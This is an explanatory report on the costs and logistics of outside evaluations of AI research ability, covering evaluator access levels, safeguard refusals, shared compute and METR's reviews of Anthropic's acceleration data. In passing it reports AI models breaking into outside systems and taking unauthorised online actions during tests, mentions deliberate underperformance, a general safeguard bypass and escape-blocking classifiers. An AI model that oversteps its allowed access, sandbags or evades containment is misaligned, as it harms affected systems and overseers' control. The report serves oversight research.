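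A three-week run would have fitted only GPT-5's access window, with no time to spare, however many GPUs the evaluator had. Renting more GPUs also doesn't give an evaluator a faster connection to the model. Testers often share one API connection with a cap on requests, according to Axios. Forty-eight simultaneous runs would use about $3,200 of tokens an hour at the rate Opus 4.7 reached on *INFERENCEBENCH*. If the cap made the agents wait, the 12,288 GPUs reserved for them would cost $30,720 per idle hour.

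Short access windows also limit what evaluators can prepare. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolds or repeat failed runs. Apollo Research first received a version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release, and decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

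Developers also have reasons to keep access windows short. Staff have to supervise the access, and a longer test may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues add that a model can change so much during 20 business days that the evaluator tests a different version from the one the public gets.

The UK institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a general way around the safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify that the final version was safe from such attacks, Transformer reports.

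Once a model is public, an evaluator can take as long as it likes, as Jaffe and Sherburn did with TasteVal. But any warning then comes after the release, and the public version has safeguards that can interfere with a test.

### How much the evaluator can see

Charnock and colleagues sort the access that evaluators might get into three levels. Each level includes what the previous one allows.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
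|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read the answers and chains of thought, including from versions with fewer safeguards | The standing instructions the model gets, its tools, its safeguards, and basic statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on their own data, and see the probability it gives to each possible next token | Tool configurations and a detailed description of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
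| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | Full internal test reports, details of the training data, and the design of its agent scaffolds | More than 20 business days |

A large research test needs little more than AL1 access to the model, since the agent works by sending ordinary requests and receiving answers. AL2 would help an evaluator who suspects that a model is deliberately underperforming, because further training can bring out abilities the model doesn't otherwise show. Seeing probabilities lets evaluators get precise results on short questions with fewer attempts. It would probably help less with a three-day run, where much of the variation comes from which experiments the agent chooses.

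The same test needs close to AL3 access to information, though. A developer's researchers use the company's own tools, so an evaluator with a worse scaffold would understate what the agent can do inside the company. OpenAI gave METR part of this information for GPT-5.6 Sol by providing a guide to setting up Codex. Full internal reports would also let an evaluator check whether its small test gives the same result as the developer's larger ones.

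The levels don't include a minimum number of requests per hour, which matters a lot when many agents work at once. They also don't cover access to the developer's research code.

The developers' main concern about deeper access is theft. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's internal design, and access to the internal calculations could reveal more. A model without safeguards could also help a dishonest evaluator commit a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, recording what evaluators do and giving them accounts that expire. They consider AL2 clearly achievable.

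Charnock and colleagues' case is weaker for AL3 and for tests on clusters. They found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a developer's private model. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where an evaluator could use a model without copying it, probably need to become more efficient to handle large computations. The authors also relied on public documents, so some evaluators may have had more access than those documents show.

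### Realistic tasks and trade secrets

Outside evaluators build research tasks from published papers or make up their own. An employee on a real project also has the company's code, training data, tools and records of earlier experiments. Outside tests can't measure how well an AI would use those records, which is part of the job, for example by noticing that a colleague tried the same idea last month and gave it up.

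Developers are unlikely to sell this material. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes fears at Anthropic and OpenAI that evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to rivals. The companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The concern is reasonable, since a few specialists like METR work with several competing developers, but a strict ban would make it harder to staff evaluations and compare companies.

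Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic shares much more with METR, whose access resembles an employee's. But that access excludes user data, legal data and information about model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. An agent can't improve an architecture without seeing it, so an evaluator with this access still couldn't base a task on Anthropic's own designs.

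A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers secret can overlap with the evidence about a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions. In a test of AI research ability, the overlap would be almost complete, because the best evidence that an agent can speed up AI research would be a better training method, which the company would want to keep secret. The evaluator could publish the score alone, but readers would have to trust its claim that the problem was hard.

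Secrecy can also make employees wary of helping evaluators informally. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with independent safety organisations. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

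Evaluators can still make their own tasks more realistic. METR lists 16 features that make real work messier than a benchmark. By Jaffe and Sherburn's own scoring, TasteVal averages 7.5 on this list, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier METR test. They say the features their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research. One is coordinating with other agents in real time, which an evaluator could add without any secrets. Hiring former employees of the developers, as TasteVal did for its human baseline, also helps because they bring experience, although they can't bring their employers' code.

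### Safeguards that block test tasks

Two of the strongest models in TasteVal, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused to do one of the eight tasks. How an evaluator counts a refusal can change a model's overall score considerably. TasteVal takes the geometric mean of a model's final task scores, so one very low score pulls down the total. A model gets 0.01 of the expert's score on any task where none of its runs beats the weak starting solution. If a model matched the expert on seven tasks and got 0.01 for refusing the eighth, its overall score would be 0.01^(1/8) = 0.56, compared with 1 if the refused task were left out.

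Jaffe and Sherburn left the refused task out instead. When they compared every model on the same seven tasks, Opus 5.5's compute multiplier was 2.25, almost the same as the 2.30 in their main results. Leaving out refused tasks is a fair way to measure ability, but it would be less reliable if models mostly refused one kind of research. For instance, research on making models resist hostile prompts requires handling such prompts, which a safeguard could easily mistake for an attack.

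Some safeguards pass a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks meant for Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). In TasteVal, Opus 4.8's compute multiplier was little more than a third of Opus 5.5's. If some steps of a research task looked like cybersecurity work, the older model might do them, and the evaluator would then be measuring a mixture of the two models.

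Another Opus 5.5 safeguard stops API users with accounts created since 31 August 2026 from editing the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic introduced it to make the model's abilities harder to copy. It could also affect scaffolds that rewrite an agent's history to keep a long run within the model's memory.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the cyber safeguards as a temporary, wider margin of safety while the company works to reduce false alarms. The model rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's standard tests, so ordinary users should seldom notice a problem. Refusals affect evaluators more, because a single one can remove an eighth of a test like TasteVal.

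Anthropic has programmes that give cybersecurity professionals and biology researchers broader access after checking who they are. A developer can also give evaluators a version with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol. This solves the refusal problem, but the developer has to trust the evaluator with a more dangerous model.

### Tighter security after the 2026 incidents

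In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Later that month Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems during security evaluations, and attributed them to a misconfigured third-party test environment. It then paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The pause was longer than most of the testing windows in the table, so a single pause could cause an evaluator to miss a whole release.

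Anthropic restarted the tests at the end of August with new conditions. Organisations that test models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards must now run them on isolated computers with no internet access by default, check the security of those computers beforehand and monitor the model throughout the test (Dey, *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*). Anthropic asked this of outside testers because the incidents had happened in third-party environments (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

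Anthropic wrote the conditions with cybersecurity tests in mind, but they would also affect a research test that used such a model to avoid refusals. Research agents normally use the internet to find papers, software and data, and the agents in both TasteVal and Kirgis and colleagues' study had access to it. An evaluator could copy useful material onto the isolated machines in advance, but then couldn't test whether an agent finds good data for itself. Kirgis and colleagues found that finding good data was one of the agents' main weaknesses.

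The concern about internet access is well founded. In August the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Constant monitoring would also be a big job in the 256-GPU example, which involves 3,456 hours of agent activity. Anthropic now uses an automatic classifier that blocks an attempt to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. If the same system monitored a research test, a false alarm halfway through a run would waste about $23,000 of GPU time. One false alarm per 1,000 hours would end three or four of the 48 runs early. The evaluator could ask to resume a run after a person had checked the alarm, but resuming quickly would require staff on call at night.

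Security problems at the developer can also make a model unavailable to outside evaluators. OpenAI slowed much of its model development in August while it secured its training and testing systems.

The rules for outsiders are a reasonable response to the incidents Anthropic reported, because those began in a third-party environment. But the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own testing, so moving a research test onto the developer's machines wouldn't by itself make it safe. Lawrence Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

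## Shared compute and infrastructure for evaluators

Evaluators often pay separately for the same work. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) calls evaluation infrastructure a public good, because everyone in the field needs it but nobody has enough reason to build it alone. Evaluators can share results, software, machines, money or the work of testing. They already share results and software, which makes small tests cheaper. Sharing them helps less with a cluster test of a new model, because someone still has to supply the GPUs, about 885,000 H100-hours per model in the 256-GPU example.

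### Results

Four evaluators can easily pay for the same test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer that runs a set of benchmarks, an academic group that repeats part of it, an auditor that runs it again and a journalist who checks a few of the scores. Most of them publish only a final number, so others can't build on their runs. If all four ran PaperBench at $9,500 each, they would spend $38,000, of which $28,500 would pay for repeats.

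Every Eval Ever is a standard file format and public database for evaluation results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Each record covers one run and lists the model, the settings, what the score means, and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. An optional second file holds the prompts, the model's answers and, for agents, every tool call. Converters translate the output of three common testing programs into the format. By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

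The same test can give very different scores depending on the settings. Researchers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on the exam-style questions of MMLU because they used different testing software. The database keeps both scores and shows how they differ, but many records lack the details needed for such a comparison. The type of service or software that ran the model is missing or marked unknown in 98% of rows.

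Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agent tests. They also want to make costs easier to work out from the records. That would be especially useful for tests of research ability, where a score means little unless readers know how many GPU-hours it took.

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) is another collection, focused on agents. It combines 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks, and the researchers spent about $10,000 on new runs for six benchmarks with little public data. Its ranking of 74 models is similar to that of Epoch AI's capability index (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But AI research is a tiny part of the collection. RE-Bench and MLE-bench together supply about 2,000 records, or 0.2% of the total, while a single benchmark of legal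 work supplies 222,000.

Stored results from a cluster test would help a second evaluator, who could reuse the human baseline. In the 256-GPU example, the experts' GPU time and pay come to $0.88 million. The logs of the agents' training runs would also give cheap tests like ComputeWise more recorded jobs to replay. Stored results can't show how good a new model is, however.

### Software

The UK AI Security Institute created Inspect, a free framework that provides the common parts of a test, such as tasks, scoring and sandboxes (isolated environments where an agent's code runs). Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the company gave up its own framework after a three-month trial, partly to avoid solving problems others had already solved.

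METR built Hawk on top of Inspect. The evaluator lists the tasks, agents and models in one file, and Hawk runs every combination on Amazon's cloud, each in its own isolated container. It stores the logs and scores in a searchable database and can scan the transcripts for cheating (METR's *Inspect Hawk* describes the system). METR says at least one government unit uses it.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard goes further and runs the tests itself. Its team found in its logs that one scaffold for τ-bench was leaking data, and removed the scaffold in December 2025. Evaluators who each kept their own logs might have missed the problem. By April 2026 the leaderboard held 26,597 attempts, but the team had paused tests of new models to work on reliability, so evaluators who relied on it for those tests would have had to wait or go elsewhere.

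Scaffolds also differ in how they report what an agent did, so testers have to adapt their scoring code to each one. In *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) propose a common interface for this reporting. They have a working version but describe it as an early proposal that still needs testing.

Shared software mostly saves engineers' time, which is under 2% of the cost of a first cluster test.

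### Machines

Several governments give researchers free time on large computers. The US programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024 with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. NAIRR accepts evaluation as a use, and its *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* for the first round of applications listed testing and evaluating AI systems among the aims the programme was most interested in.

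Researchers can get a small start-up award from the NAIRR Pilot within two weeks of sending a short description, while a full-scale request takes a three-page proposal (Texas Tech University, *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot*, 2025). Projects in the 2024 round lasted 12 months (University of Rhode Island, *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research*, 2024). Requests had no fixed upper limit, but Granted AI, a grant-listing site, puts the largest awards at roughly $3.5 million in cloud resources. That would buy 1.4 million H100-hours at $2.50 each, enough for the 256-GPU test, or about 586,000 at Amazon's reserved-block price of $5.97, which is two-thirds of what the test needs.

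The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026, and NSF is now making the resource a permanent part of its research infrastructure (Government Executive, 2026). NSF is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for it (Bruch, 2026). The centre will coordinate the organisations that provide computing time, but the award doesn't cover research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The supply of GPUs therefore still depends on what agencies and companies contribute. Senators have reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law (MeriTalk).

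Britain's equivalent, the AI Research Resource, includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI and Zenith. In a 2026 call, the UK government offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI over 6 or 12 months. If one of those hours is equivalent to one H100-hour, the largest award would cover the agent's 48 runs. It would even cover a first test with the human baseline, spare nodes and rehearsals, which takes about 1.3 million hours.

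However, the call was for AI in science, with priorities such as nuclear fusion and new materials. Another priority was "AI-driven research and scientific discovery", so an evaluator could argue that a test of research agents belonged there. A smaller British route gives researchers 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, according to UKRI, the public body that funds research. That would be enough to run TasteVal on five models but only about half of one run on 256 GPUs.

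American scientists can also apply to the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC). Its 2026 call offered up to 10,000 node-hours on nodes with four A100s each, or 40,000 GPU-hours (Griffin 2026, *NERSC Opens Perlmutter Supercomputer for AI-for-Science Proposals*). The A100 is older and slower than the H100, so the table overstates what this award could do.

| Largest award | GPU-hours | Complete runs on 256 GPUs | Share of the 48-run test |
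|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, at $2.50 an hour | 1.4 million | 75 | 158% |
| NAIRR, at $5.97 an hour | 586,000 | 31 | 66% |
| UK call for AI in science | 1.4 million | 75 | 158% |
| UK smaller route | 10,000 | None | 1% |
| NERSC | 40,000 | 2 | 5% |

Only the largest British and American awards are big enough, and an evaluator would have to compete with scientists for them. An award of GPU-hours also doesn't guarantee that 256 GPUs will be free at once. The same questions apply to the European Union's AI factories and to CalCompute, the public cluster planned in California.

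The timing of these awards suits tests of public models much better than tests of unreleased ones. One 256-GPU cluster would take 144 days to complete the 48 runs, which fits within a six-month project. But the British call closed on 17 July and the earliest projects started on 24 August, more than five weeks later. Most testing windows would have opened and closed in that time. To test a model before release, an evaluator would have to win an award in advance and hold it until the developer was ready.

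### Queues and idle machines

Evaluators could avoid the queue by sharing their own cluster. Finishing the 48 runs in a two-week window would take 3,072 H100s, which would cost $67 million a year at $2.50 an hour each. Testing four models a year would use only 13% of the cluster's capacity, and even testing 20 would use only two-thirds.

That is a strong argument for using a public research cluster, where other people's work can fill the gaps between tests. The evaluators would then need priority, because developers won't delay a model's release while evaluators wait in the queue. Administrators could save and stop other jobs when a testing window opened, and restart them two weeks later. With four windows a year, other users would lose 3,072 GPUs for eight weeks in total. They would have good reason to object, so the programme would probably have to buy extra capacity or give them more computing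 time later.

### Models that stay with the developer

A shared cluster can run an agent's experiments, but a closed model stays on its developer's servers, so the cluster has to call it remotely. The agent's scaffold sends the model a record of the work so far, receives the next action and carries it out on the cluster. Hawk passes these requests through a proxy that manages access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

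Under this arrangement, the cluster's GPUs may sit idle whenever the developer's service fails or limits requests. The developer can read the tasks, since the requests contain them. The cluster also needs an outside connection, which makes it harder to contain a model with reduced safeguards. Hawk can put each sandbox in a small virtual machine that reaches only the addresses the evaluator names, which keeps the agent off the rest of the internet.

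Evaluators can run an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, on the shared cluster instead of calling it remotely. This takes extra GPUs, and it doesn't help with the closed models that evaluators most want to test before release.

A secure enclave might let a developer send a closed model to the cluster without exposing its weights. The hardware keeps the enclave's memory encrypted, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. The developer gets a signed statement from the chip of which software the enclave is running. If this matches the software both sides agreed on, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the key to unlock them. The model then runs on the same cluster as the experiments, so the evaluator's tasks never have to leave the cluster.

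Enclaves don't seem ready for this. Besides the efficiency problem Charnock and colleagues raised, a frontier model would need an enclave that covers many GPUs. The developer would also be storing its most valuable files in someone else's building, where a hardware flaw could expose them. Remote calls avoid that risk, so a developer has little reason to prefer an enclave unless evaluators or governments insist.

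Government sites may be the easiest place to try shared infrastructure for evaluators. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, the agreements that its testing centre, CAISI, signed with developers in 2026 support testing in classified environments. The agreements don't necessarily involve moving the model weights.

### Money

Developers and donors could pay into a common fund and let a separate body decide which tests to support. If four developers evenly split the cost of the $12 million programme that tests one new model a year from each of them, each would pay $3 million, which a company the size of OpenAI could easily afford.

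The main benefit of a shared fund would be independence from any one company. Adan and colleagues cite the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who rely on industry's machines feel pressure to avoid findings that could end their access. A single company would have less power over a fund with many contributors than over an evaluator that uses the company's credits, especially if the contributors had committed their money for several years. But if developers supplied most of the money, they could together shrink the fund when the commitments ended.

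NAIRR already pools contributions of this kind. According to Granted AI, it has 14 federal agencies and more than 25 private and nonprofit partners. Because OpenAI supports the pool, an evaluator could use it to test OpenAI's models, though the programme would at least act as an intermediary.

Adan and colleagues recommend multi-year access that evaluators can renew. For a test run on a cluster, the fund would do better to pay for reserved machines, with dates that can be moved, than to hand out credits that may expire.

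### Testing once for many

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale mainly supplies training data to AI developers. The institute and Scale would design the tests together, and Scale would run them. A developer could test a model once and, if it wished, share the results with safety institutes around the world.

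Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities of their own. If four institutes each ran the 256-GPU test on the same model, they would spend $8.8 million on the agents' GPU time, and running it once would save $6.6 million. But a developer that can choose whether to share its results may share only the good ones.

The partnership produced joint work on testing methods, and Scale says it has worked in similar ways with Korea, the UK and other governments. Yet in May 2026, Scale AI complained in *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) that the US government still had no standing, independent capability to evaluate new models. The post names no developer that had tested a model once and shared the results with several institutes.

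Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that same month, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. This suggests the US government had more capability than Scale's post implies, and Scale had a commercial interest in a larger role for outside testers. But on a budget of $10 million a year, those evaluations can't have included many cluster tests.

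The international network of safety institutes also shares infrastructure in its joint tests. In the 2025 test of models in ten languages, Singapore's institute ran everything on its own platform and developed the guide for human reviewers and the scoring tool. This avoided duplicate work but gave the other institutes little means of repeating the test.

Adan and colleagues propose conditions to prevent this. Each participant would lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and would have its own access to the model and to compute. It could also publish separately and keep using the tools it helped build. Giving every participant its own 256 GPUs would cancel the savings, but participants could take turns on one cluster, with each in charge of its own tasks.

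Mistakes in a shared test also affect everyone who uses it. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM and compared the results with the official records. On one test, the official records contained only empty answers from the model Pythia, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another, the official run and the rerun used different questions even though both followed the same instructions.

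Some repetition is worth paying for. Rerunning one of the eight cluster tasks with six seeds could reveal a broken setup and would cost about $276,000 in GPU time, an eighth of the cost of repeating the whole test.

### Keeping tasks secret

The more people use a task, the more likely it is to leak. Replacing one leaked task in the 256-GPU example would take two new expert attempts, costing about $109,000 in GPU time and pay, plus the work of designing the task.

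Evaluators can share results and infrastructure without publishing their tasks. Every Eval Ever accepts a record of the scores without the prompts and answers. Its maintainers don't alter a record after accepting it, so evaluators should remove anything secret before submitting. Hawk can restrict who sees the logs for a given group of models, which would let several evaluators use one system without reading each other's transcripts.

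Such precautions keep outsiders from checking scores properly, because they can't see the tasks. Evaluators could publish each task, along with the full logs, when they retire it. Others could then check old results and use the recordings in cheaper tests, but someone would have to keep paying for replacement tasks.

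## Developers' own measurements of AI research, and outside reviews of them

A developer already has the newest model, a large cluster, its own research code and staff who can run all of them. In the lightest form of outside oversight, the developer does the measuring and an outsider checks the evidence. The check takes staff time and almost no GPUs, but the outsider sees only what the developer chose to measure and agreed to share.

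### What the developers measure

Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. In September 2026 the company reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude models rated the work, so the index is too high if they overstate what other Claude models contribute. If Anthropic changed the rating model partway through, some of the growth may not be real. People could check the ratings by rating a random sample of each month's work themselves, without seeing the model's ratings.

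Even if the 26% is accurate, it couldn't explain a large speed-up by itself. If the index counts researchers' time and Claude does its 26% instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the research would go at most 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from Claude helping with work that people lead.

The index is also hard to extrapolate. Going from under 1% to 26% takes at least 4.7 doublings, and fewer than two more would bring the share to 100%. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of the year. But people probably hand over the easiest work first, so the last of the work could take much longer to automate than the trend suggests.

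OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, the agents still needed human help in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. That figure excludes failed tasks. For example, if agents completed 80% of such tasks and needed help with 55% of those, they would have completed 36% of all the tasks alone (0.8 × 0.45).

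Anthropic also measures how much code is added to its codebase. Contributors added 8 times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him, and only Claude checked his mathematics.

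The effect of extra code on research output depends heavily on the code's quality. In a simple model, output grows by a factor of c^s, where c is the growth factor for useful code and s is the weight of coding in research. If s is 1/2, 8 times the code gives 8^(1/2) = 2.8 times the output. If half of the new code is padding, c is 4 and the output doubles. If s is also 1/3 instead of 1/2, the output grows 1.6 times.

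Developers rely on such measures partly because their tests have become too easy. One example in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is CORE-Bench, in which an agent must rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and within 15 months their scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. Anthropic also argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies.

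Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated by August 2026, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than in its previous report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

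### METR's May 2026 review

Saturated tests had already been a problem in February, when Anthropic argued in a report that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The company relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools.

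METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also worried that people might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

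The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The opening line stated that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether stricter precautions applied, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and a "very unlikely" answer option for probabilities under 1%.

METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably true but wanted the company to argue for it.

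METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested this, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Reviewers of an unreleased model have no public use to examine, so they depend much more on the developer's evidence.

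The review took nine weeks, from 6 March to publication on 8 May. Anthropic gave a small METR team the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report and some results from its monitoring for faster progress. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information or block publication. It did neither. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

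### What staff surveys can show

Between February and April 2026, METR ran a much larger survey of its own, asking 349 researchers, engineers and managers in technical jobs how they used AI tools at work, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts. A survey like this doesn't require a computing cluster, access to an unreleased model or secret research code.

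The larger sample reduces random error. If the participants were a random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points with 349 people, compared with about 25 points with 16. But a larger sample doesn't correct the bias if people misjudge their own productivity in the same direction.

METR (2025) ran a randomised trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, but the developers thought it was making them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and current tools are much better, so the 19% slowdown is out of date. The gap between the developers' impressions and the measured times is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

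In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported half that gain, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company. For example, a researcher who writes code faster still has to wait for training runs to finish.

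A survey also becomes outdated quickly. If self-reported gains can double in a few months, answers collected between February and April show little about the models that developers were using by the end of the year. Repeating the same questions every quarter would at least show a trend, as long as people kept overestimating by about the same amount.

### METR's November 2026 assessment

On 5 November, METR published two reports on Anthropic. One reviewed the section on automated research in the company's August risk report. The other was the broader assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, for which METR worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October.

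METR had far more to work with than in the spring. According to its own summary, which thezvi quotes, it saw:

- scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts the agents spent on them
- figures on training compute, on the efficiency of training methods and on spending on AI agents
- headcounts, surveys, counts of code by team and documents on research that AI had done autonomously

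METR also interviewed about 15 important staff members. Two of Anthropic's leading researchers on measuring acceleration met often with METR's team, collected data and did some of the analysis. At METR's top advertised salary, 11 weeks of one person's work costs about $106,000, or about 3% of the estimated cost of a first test on 256 GPUs.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number per model. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Both versions use item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tests on one scale. In its simplest form, the chance that a model of ability a solves a task of difficulty d is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). This is 50% when a equals d, and 73% when a is one unit higher.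 A model can therefore get a score without taking every test, and the index still works if a few tests are saturated, as long as harder ones are available.

The method measures acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.7, which left out the newest unreleased models. thezvi thinks the public models alone could still fit a single jump in progress with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9, though, so most of the measured acceleration was already visible without them.

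METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI.

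If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its earlier rate instead of 2 times. AI would therefore be multiplying Anthropic's rate of progress by 2/1.2 = 1.67, which is consistent with the company's August statement that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research. But METR also read a private version of the August report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

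Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes doubling the rate of progress. Whether the company had crossed it is a matter of judgement, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2. Based on her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's team had some internal disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The index may exaggerate improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster.

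METR found no serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would slow progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Figures that outsiders could check

METR had to rely on Anthropic for most of its data, but outsiders can estimate some useful figures without a developer's help. Chan and colleagues recommend that third parties use public sources to estimate how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its compute. Denain and Wu did something similar for MiniMax and Z.ai.

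Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive figures, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Third parties could also write surveys and supply time-tracking software for companies to use. The table shows who could track some of their metrics and how a reviewer might check the results.

| Metric | Who could track it | How a reviewer might check it |
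|---|---|---|
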